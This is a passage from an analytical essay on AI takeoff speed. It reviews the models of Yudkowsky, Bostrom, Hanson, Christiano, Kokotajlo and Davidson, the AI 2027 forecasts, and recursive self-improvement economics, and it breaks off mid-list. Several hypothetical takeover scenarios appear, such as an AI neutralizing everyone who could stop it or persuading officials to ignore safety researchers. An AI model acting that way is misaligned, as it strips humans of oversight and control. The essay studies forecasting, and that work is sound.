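Yudkowsky considers it an open problem how much further improvement an AI gets by applying each improvement to itself. He uses k, the number of new neutrons per neutron in a reactor, as a metaphor for this return and describes three cases.

If k is below one, the process fizzles. The argument for this case is that most interesting problems involve a search through exponentially many possibilities, so steady gains need exponentially more computing. Suppose an effort of w brings a gain equal to the natural logarithm of w. An effort of 1,000 then brings a gain of 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its effort, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies achieve little more than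 one. People are cheaper to employ than the machines. Faster chips hardly help, so manufacturers stop developing them, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

Yudkowsky uses the term "intelligence combustion" for the scenario in which k is slightly above one, and he attributes roughly this view to Hanson. On this view, the world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Moving from carbon-based to silicon-based agents need not change this, and a single AI would be insignificant beside more than seven billion people. The first AI systems are expensive and do a small share of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper they do more of it, and growth speeds up smoothly until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, which gives people some chance to react.

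If k is far above one and reinvestment is quick, intelligence explodes. People made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite how they think. An AI could put its gains into all three. In this scenario, an AI begins by rewriting its own software and ends up with molecular factories. Yudkowsky also argues that human evolution shows no diminishing returns, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But this comparison supports his argument only if the two steps were about equally large, and he admits that they are hard to quantify.

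The value of k for an AI depends on the units used to measure intelligence, whereas a given reactor has a single k because physicists can count neutrons. If successive versions of an AI score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, each gain is half the one before, so k is 0.5 and the score never passes 2. If we relabel each score s as 1/(2 − s), the same versions score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each gain is now twice the one before, so k is 2 and the score grows without limit, even though the machines are the same.

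### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's equation for takeoff is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. People supply most of the effort at first, but later the system does, so optimization power grows with the system's intelligence, I. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

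Hoffman works through the possibilities in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. In the table below, the system supplies all the effort. It starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first gains one unit of intelligence per unit of time.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change | Intelligence at time t | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | 1 | 1 + t | 999 |
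| Rises as the square root of I | √I | (1 + t/2)² | 61 |
| Constant | I | e^t | 6.9 |
| Falls as 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 |

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gets better at research as fast as the research gets harder, so its intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence becomes infinite at time 1.

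According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's example of the falling case doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a model in which people and the system contribute equally at the start, and people's constant effort alone would have doubled the system's intelligence in 18 months.

Bostrom cites the history of computing as evidence for falling recalcitrance. If computers double in capacity every 18 months while the effort of improving them stays the same, each unit of capacity must take less and less effort to add. Thorstad objects that computing capacity isn't intelligence and that the effort did not stay the same. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers sustained the doublings only by using far more labor and capital. Hoffman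 raises the same problem and notes that Bostrom himself mentions the growing investment.

Bostrom also expects a new system to improve quickly by reading everything ever written or by moving to more hardware. Gains like these come only once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* also asked why a machine that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. Language models have since provided evidence for the commenter's view, because developers train them on a large part of the internet while the models are still worse than people at many things.

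Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. He replaces general intelligence with one ability, prediction, which he thinks any self-improving system would need. A system that updates its beliefs from data can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
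- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can collect better data, for which it has to interact with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't undergo an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting its own code. The limits he describes hold in any units, because a perfect calculation is perfect on every scale. But he doesn't show how far below them a system would start. If today's programs waste most of their computing power, an AI could pass people long before it reached a limit. He allows that a system might also obtain hardware and data, and he doesn't claim that his argument is decisive.

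### The same explosion in other units

Bostrom's falling case is the most dramatic in the table, so it is a good test of how much depends on the choice of units. Intelligence starts at 1 and follows 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Relabeling each level I as J = I/(1 + I) keeps every level in the same order, but the new score follows 1/(2 − t) and climbs smoothly from 0.5 to 1 over the same period.

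Suppose that time 1 is one year away, and that three feats become possible at particular levels.

| Hypothetical feat | Day | Intelligence as I | Intelligence as J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Improves its own code better than its makers can | 183 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Designs a new drug alone | 329 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Designs a molecular factory | 361 | 100 | 0.99 |

People have the same 32 days between the drug and the factory whether they graph I or J, although a graph of I would alarm anyone and a graph of J probably wouldn't.

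Forecasts can depend on the units even when the equation doesn't. J, like I, grows at a rate equal to its own square. An engineer who had recorded only J would therefore fit the same equation as a colleague who had recorded I, but she would predict infinite intelligence at the end of the second year, while her colleague would predict it at the end of the first. Both fits would match the machine's behavior perfectly until the end of the first year, so the engineers could not use earlier data to decide which prediction to believe.

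Progress can be called explosive without a unit of intelligence if the word describes when feats are achieved. Suppose people working alone would have needed forty years to get from the drug to the molecular factory. A machine that does it in 32 days has made explosive progress, whatever its intelligence score. This judgment requires a list of feats, a clock and some idea of how long people would have taken. Someone has to choose the feats, but people who disagree about the definition of intelligence can often agree that a molecular factory matters.

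Bostrom's equation also works without a unit of intelligence if we use it to calculate times. The time between stages is the effort needed divided by the effort available. If the next version takes 1,000 researcher-years to design and the current one does the work of 500 researchers, the next version will be ready in two years. If the version after that takes 2,000 researcher-years, but by then the system does the work of 4,000 researchers, it will be ready in six months. Progress keeps accelerating as long as the available effort grows faster than the effort needed. Researcher-years are still hard to measure, though.

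### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he doubts that it will grow as the "singularity hypothesis" requires. As he defines it, this hypothesis claims that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Even exponential growth may be too slow for a hard takeoff. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Most people who expect a hard takeoff therefore assume that growth will be faster than exponential and that it will last. Thorstad compares this with world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it to become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that population will level off at around 11 billion. He concludes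 that a claim of such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence.

The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a growth curve will continue, and real explosions also end when their fuel runs out. But the comparison doesn't show how high AI will get before it levels off.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers find the easiest ones first, and each later one takes more work. In the 1950s, for example, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they won approval for less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems that remain, regardless of who works on them. Economists have since tried to estimate the returns to research on AI itself.

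Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He accepts that science now seems to progress at a roughly constant rate despite exponential growth in money and researchers, but he suspects this is mostly because each researcher contributes less in a large group. If so, a single fast mind would avoid much of the loss. He adds that on any plausible account of how hard chips are to design, faster researchers would improve them faster. To cancel this benefit, the difficulty would have to rise sharply just as AI took over the research, and he sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

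This answers anyone who thinks that progress would continue at exactly the old pace. But the acceleration could fade after several rounds even if difficulty never rises suddenly. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but become severe over many orders of magnitude. So the two could both be right about different stages of self-improvement.

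Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the other tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, power stations and factories, and some chip factories already cost billions of dollars. Hardware also faces physical limits, because the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and packing more together makes chips harder to cool.

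These limits rule out infinite speed but allow some very fast takeoffs. A tenfold speed-up turns ten years of research into one. If only a hundredth of the work can't be sped up, the limit is a hundredfold, and ten years become about five weeks. Yudkowsky also expects an AI to avoid slow investments where it can. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, comes to more than six thousandfold over a year, far more than a project that returns a hundredfold after the same year. An AI would therefore prefer rewriting its code to building factories. He concedes that improvements to code will eventually reach a limit, so this reply depends on how much better an AI could become on the hardware it already has.

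Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

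Whether intelligence appears to grow linearly or exponentially depends heavily on the choice of units. Chess gains that look linear in Elo points look exponential when measured as odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has. METR's time horizon, which has doubled repeatedly, has since become a candidate. It weakens the argument that performance grows only linearly, which is true on some measures but not others, though it doesn't show that the best models are thousands of times more intelligent than their predecessors.

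His most important question is why a system several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person should have godlike powers. Some believers set the target for superintelligence at two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Neither target has a definite meaning without a scale that measures gaps or ratios.

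Without a single scale of intelligence, believers in a hard takeoff can't infer what a machine could do from the claim that it is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Thorstad also can't infer that a takeoff would be slow from the time it takes for intelligence to grow a thousandfold, because a machine that outdoes people at everything might be a thousand times as intelligent as a person on one scale and 1.2 times as intelligent on another. Both sides have to argue separately about what it would take for a machine to acquire each dangerous power.

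### Faster without being smarter

Computing speed has a natural unit, so the feedback argument can be stated in terms of speed rather than intelligence. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months. They would then work twice as fast, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take three years in total.

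Yudkowsky doesn't believe these exact numbers, and chip factories wouldn't keep up with them. He uses the calculation to argue that the old trend in computing would not hold if much faster minds did the research. A mind running a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates to Turing's in less than 21 hours. It would be odd to expect such a mind to need another 18 months to design its next computer, though it might still have to wait for someone to build it.

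Hutter warns that such a "speed explosion" need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software people in a simulated world. If the computers that run it speed up everything equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. They think the same thoughts in the same order and are no more intelligent than before. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, each one is still as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter doubts that adding members always helps.

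Hutter finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. If a software person speeds up while her surroundings don't, she has more time to think about each thing she sees. Her decisions should then improve, at least until she runs out of useful things to think about.

People outside wouldn't necessarily see an intelligence explosion either. They could record the simulated society and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind. The inhabitants would also have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might eventually see only a strange physical process. If the society stayed the same size and just used its matter more efficiently, it would be a curiosity. If it kept turning more of the outside world into computers, people would be competing with it for resources, and Hutter expects them to lose.

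He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders can perceive one. This may matter less for a hard takeoff than it seems. A society of ordinary minds running a million times faster than normal could design weapons, drugs and computers long before anyone outside had begun to organize a response. People could date its effects on the outside world even if they could never tell whether it had become more intelligent.

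### One machine or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these questions in 2008. Both expected AI to bring very rapid change. They disagreed mainly about whether the whole economy would speed up together or a single system would leave everyone else behind.

Hanson bases his forecast on measured economic growth. According to his figures, which Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of nearly 280 with farming and 60 with industry. Another change on that scale would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself predicted a week to a month, after a transition lasting a few years at most. His forecast of such rapid growth involves no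 claim about anyone's intelligence, because he measures total output.

Hanson doubts that one project could capture this growth. He imagines UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and it had never become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. His explanation is that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asks why a small team of AI minds would do better.

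Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved their users' minds, and that the deciding factor is how quickly a project's output becomes its input. Unlike Engelbart's tools, human brains did take over the world from other animals. He also thinks Hanson's forecasts leave out the most important changes. Hanson modelled an economy that copies existing human minds, but Yudkowsky argues that larger, faster or better-designed minds should be worth more than extra copies, just as no number of chimpanzees can do a person's intellectual work. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean it is negligible.

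This reflects an underlying disagreement about which quantities to trust. Hanson prefers measures and concepts that have already worked on familiar cases, because people can easily invent new abstractions but can't test them against the far future. Yudkowsky argues that a measured trend depends on the people and machines that produce it, and may not continue when they change. He also complains that everyone who forecasts from past cases chooses different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power, and an online critic chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true.

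Hanson's quantities are easier to check, but they describe a world in which people did all the research. Yudkowsky may have identified the right causes, but he has no numbers for them and admits that they gave him only a vague prediction of "way up". Neither approach does much to settle whether a single project will win, because economic growth and self-improvement could both be fast.

In Hoffman's model, an AI can divide its effort between writing better software for itself and earning money to buy hardware. If software and hardware contribute equally to its performance, it does best by splitting its effort evenly. It then depends on the rest of the economy for half of what it needs, however intelligent it is. But if the leading project keeps its software secret, it can build a large advantage over its nearest rival. Hanson expects such secrets to leak, as they did in farming and industry.

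The leading companies have so far stayed close together on the Epoch index, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But people still direct most of the research at these companies, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when people no longer do.

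## Takeoff defined by output, tasks and milestones

Several later writers followed Hanson in forecasting a takeoff without estimating anyone's intelligence. They asked how much time would pass between events that people could in principle date, such as a doubling of output.

### Doublings of world output

In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. The definition therefore depends on whether the economy spends time growing at an intermediate rate. Christiano expected this to happen because developers would first build somewhat weaker AI that was nearly as useful.

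A takeoff that is slow in this sense could still quadruple the world economy in five years. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems transform it before superintelligence exists. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky called that description disingenuous. He said the changes come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today.

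Smooth progress can also fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that outgrows the rest of the economy but stays too small to matter until shortly before it takes over. Someone replying to the post worked out how fast the sector would have to grow. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year, and AI's output triples annually. The first one-year doubling starts when AI also produces 100 units, because total output then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI produced about one unit, so total output almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in the rest of the economy would complete that doubling, which makes this takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

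If AI's output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only 12.5 units. Total output had risen by about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's output grew at the same exponential rate throughout. The definition measures speed and doesn't show whether growth was discontinuous.

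AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes a search of history for anything faster than a slow takeoff. The researchers looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. They found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC.

- Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
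- It doubled in the six thousand years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. This is when farming began.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. The list has only two fast takeoffs in twelve thousand years, but Hanson counts only two great changes in growth since people first farmed, farming itself and industry, and farming passes as fast. The figures for such early dates come from very sparse records.

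World output has its own weights, which come from how much people spend on each good. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper, and half on goods whose prices don't change. The whole basket now costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same money still buys slightly less than twice as much, so neither price cut doubles output. If people had spent 60% of their money on the first kind of goods, the tenfold price cut would have raised output about 2.2 times. Whether output doubles can therefore depend more on a modest difference in spending than on a thousandfold difference in how cheaply AI can make things.

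### Losing control before growth rises

Yudkowsky's main forecast is that the economy grows by 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. If an AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, he would count that as the first one-year doubling of output, and he thinks that obviously no four-year doubling would come before it. He expects laws and habits to hold output near its trend until an AI can get around them. For example, an AI that can drive a car still can't put cars on the road without officials' consent.

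Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reaches a similar conclusion with less certainty. He thinks the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but the two might require different AI abilities and would follow them after different delays, so it would be a coincidence if they arrived together.

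He gives many ways in which humans could lose control before output rises. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. New robots might take years to raise output because they need testing and factories first, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Or an AI might only need to persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring the small group of researchers who consider it dangerous.

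Matthew Barnett adds in a comment on the post that growth usually lags behind technology. He quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, so such an invention may at first reduce output.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric* said the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. On that comparison, growth was already speeding up while Europe took over, so 1700 is weaker evidence that people can lose control in an ordinary economy.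 Kokotajlo replies that the point of no return had already passed by 1700. He also admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and it shows at most that conquest can come before growth speeds up.

His invented cases make the logical point better. In one, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff, even though people lost control almost at the start.

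Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to rise first, because AI companies would develop products much faster than other industries do. Each generation of AI would then have months or years to speed up the economy before a much better one replaced it. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. World output isn't growing at anything like 19% a year, the rate needed to double it in four years. If AI took over that soon, the takeover would come before any four-year doubling, as Kokotajlo had warned.

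Kokotajlo proposed a different definition. A takeoff is slow to the extent that, in the period leading up to the point of no return,

- smaller AI failures give people something to learn from;
- the important AI systems differ from one another;
- people are widely alarmed about the risks;
- many projects share in the progress;
- the world is already changing in strange and important ways.

None of these five conditions specifies a length of time, so an eight-month takeoff could meet all of them and a ten-year takeoff could meet none. Anyone applying them also has to weigh them against each other, because a takeoff might involve many competing projects but no warnings. Kokotajlo accepts this imprecision because he would rather refine a definition of what matters than use a precise definition of something else.

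### The share of work that AI could do

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, avoids defining takeoff by economic growth for a similar reason: AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed its effect on output. He instead uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His takeoff begins at 20% and ends at 100%.

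Cognitive tasks include everything people do with their brains, including part of a plumber's job. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from switching to AI and could make the switch within a year if they prioritized it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people now doing the work. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labor, so automating a fifth of that labor would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

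Davidson's takeoff period ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the stretch below the human level because he thinks people disagree most about its speed. His three years and Bostrom's "minutes to days" are therefore estimates for different periods. Davidson's guess of less than a year from full automation to superintelligence covers a period closer to Bostrom's.

He gets to three years roughly as follows.

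1. He measures AI progress by "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If better methods make each calculation ten times as useful as in 2020, one calculation counts as ten.
2. He estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size suggest something closer to a hundredfold.
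3. If people do all the research, he expects effective compute to grow about threefold a year on average. A 10,000-fold gap then takes eight years.
4. A more careful economic model raises this to twelve years. Letting AI do more and more of the research as it improves brings it down to five.
5. He then runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs take less than ten months, and a tenth take more than twelve years.

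The median is below five years partly because some combinations of values are impossible. For example, if full automation needs only a hundred times more effective compute than existing systems use, the gap can't be 10,000-fold. After allowing for things the model leaves out, Davidson also forecasts a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

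Davidson's definition contains no level of intelligence, but his model, according to Astral Codex Ten, ranks every present and future AI on a one-dimensional scale of effective compute and assumes that more of it means more ability. People don't need a place on this scale, because the model only has to specify which tasks AI can do at each level. Davidson illustrates this with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which rising water covers arithmetic and chess first and science later. A single scale is a fair simplification if extra training improves most skills together. But in what Epoch AI calls a contingent world, developers could use the same effective compute to automate very different tasks, depending on what they trained the AI to do.

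Davidson's model assumed that investment would surge after a "wake-up" in about 2034. Within months of the report, Astral Codex Ten considered this far too late. An earlier surge brings the whole takeoff forward, but it could also make it longer. Companies can close part of Davidson's gap by moving a larger share of the world's chips into their biggest training runs, but only once. If they do so before AI can perform 20% of tasks, it won't help them go from 20% to 100%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for full automation, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the report. These differences are much smaller than the range of either forecast.

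The weights given to tasks affect when Davidson's takeoff starts but not when it ends, because all tasks add up to 100% under any weighting. Davidson calls his choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary". A 5% threshold might reflect one isolated success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The result also depends on which year's prices are used to weight the work. Suppose AI takes over work that earned 20% of all pay in 2020, competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, and nothing else changes. At 2020 prices, AI does 20% of the work and the takeoff has begun, but at the new prices it does only about 2.4% (2 parts in 82) and the takeoff seems far away. Keeping the 2020 weights avoids this problem, but provides no weights for kinds of work that didn't exist then.

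### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo left OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project to write it. A forecast he wrote in 2021 had turned out to read like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the following years.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a hard one in the looser sense. The project now forecasts several milestones between those two points.

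| Milestone | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Automate all white-collar work |

The first two definitions account for uneven abilities without requiring anyone to score each skill. An AI may write code brilliantly and plan projects badly, and the company weighs those skills when it decides which loss would hurt more. But no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so forecasters have to guess what it would choose.

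AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario had its fictional leading company three to nine months ahead.

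Even this grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating, the graders averaged within categories first and got 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. All these figures are below 100%, so reality was behind the scenario under either method.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that new data had led him to think METR's time horizons were doubling every four months. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take people three years, with 80% success, and he reduced this to one year. With a doubling time of four months,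 this change in his judgment of where the milestone lies brings the date about six months closer by itself.

By August the project put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on revenue and on their preferred measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolate the speed-up minus one, so three doublings would take a 1.5-fold speed-up to twofold, then threefold, then fivefold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

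That month the project's forecasts changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They calculate that, if METR is right, this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

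"Five months ahead" describes one measure, so we can't compare it directly with the 65%, which averages many. But AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule in the February grading, so the averaging doesn't explain the whole reversal. METR's estimate is rough, as METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how long the acceleration can last.

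In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*. He argues that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizons, but it applies less to the November update, which relied mostly on an estimate for Anthropic, a company Naam had little data on.

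### Prices and purposes as weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that nothing in nature favors one weighted scale of intelligence over another. Measuring output partly answers this objection because the weights are prices, which no researcher picks. Two economists who disagree completely about what intelligence is can still calculate similar figures for world output. Such figures are much harder to rig than a scale based on a homemade list of mental skills.

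But prices measure what buyers will pay, which can be a poor guide to danger. Kokotajlo observed in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably speed up the growth of the world economy. The ability to design a plague, for example, might add almost nothing to output. An economist can correctly give it a tiny weight when measuring output, but she shouldn't then use output to estimate how much time is left to prevent a disaster.

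When a measure has a stated purpose, people can argue about how well it serves that purpose. The AI Futures Project gave computing power less weight because it wanted to track what AI can do, and a critic could reply that computing power predicts ability better than the project thinks. Christiano wanted to know whether powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Output is a reasonable measure of that, but a worse measure of whether people can still change course. These disagreements are partly about facts, unlike a dispute over whether memory deserves more points than vision for its own sake.

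Some numbers in a definition are arbitrary even when the definition is chosen for a purpose. Nothing about the economy makes four years the right period for Christiano's slower doubling, or 20% the right start for Davidson's takeoff. Forecasters can test whether such a number matters by changing it and seeing whether their answer changes. A forecaster who expects output to go from 3% annual growth to a doubling in days will call the takeoff fast whether the slower doubling is set at three years or six. Changing the numbers doesn't help in Kokotajlo's story of the AI that costs $10,000 an hour, because output and control give opposite answers there, and people have to decide which one they were asking about.

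## Self-improvement described as growth in research output

Prices and dates can show when a takeoff happens, but not why it would be fast. The usual explanation is still Good's feedback loop, in which better machines design better machines. Economists have restated it in terms of a quantity they can measure, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given test score. If a better training method reaches the same score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. By their figures, the efficiency of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Unlike Bostrom's "intelligence", efficiency has a true zero,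 "twice as efficient" means the same thing at every level, and nobody has to place a person on the scale.

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, and a company runs as many of them as its chips allow. If the company finds a way to run each one with half the computing power, it can run twice as many on the same chips, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this an "efficiency explosion", because the researchers multiply without any of them becoming more intelligent.

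### When the loop speeds up

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that feedback alone doesn't determine how fast something grows. More researchers speed up the search for improvements, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025) present a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

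- If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress gradually slows down.
- If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after it takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in the ideal model infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

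Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, progress continues at the same pace, because the workforce has doubled too.

Forethought derives the general condition from a standard economic model of innovation.

1. Let A be efficiency and L the number of researchers. In the model, A rises at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β).
2. The exponent λ is the return to research labor. If it is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Economists usually assume a figure of 1 or less, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work.
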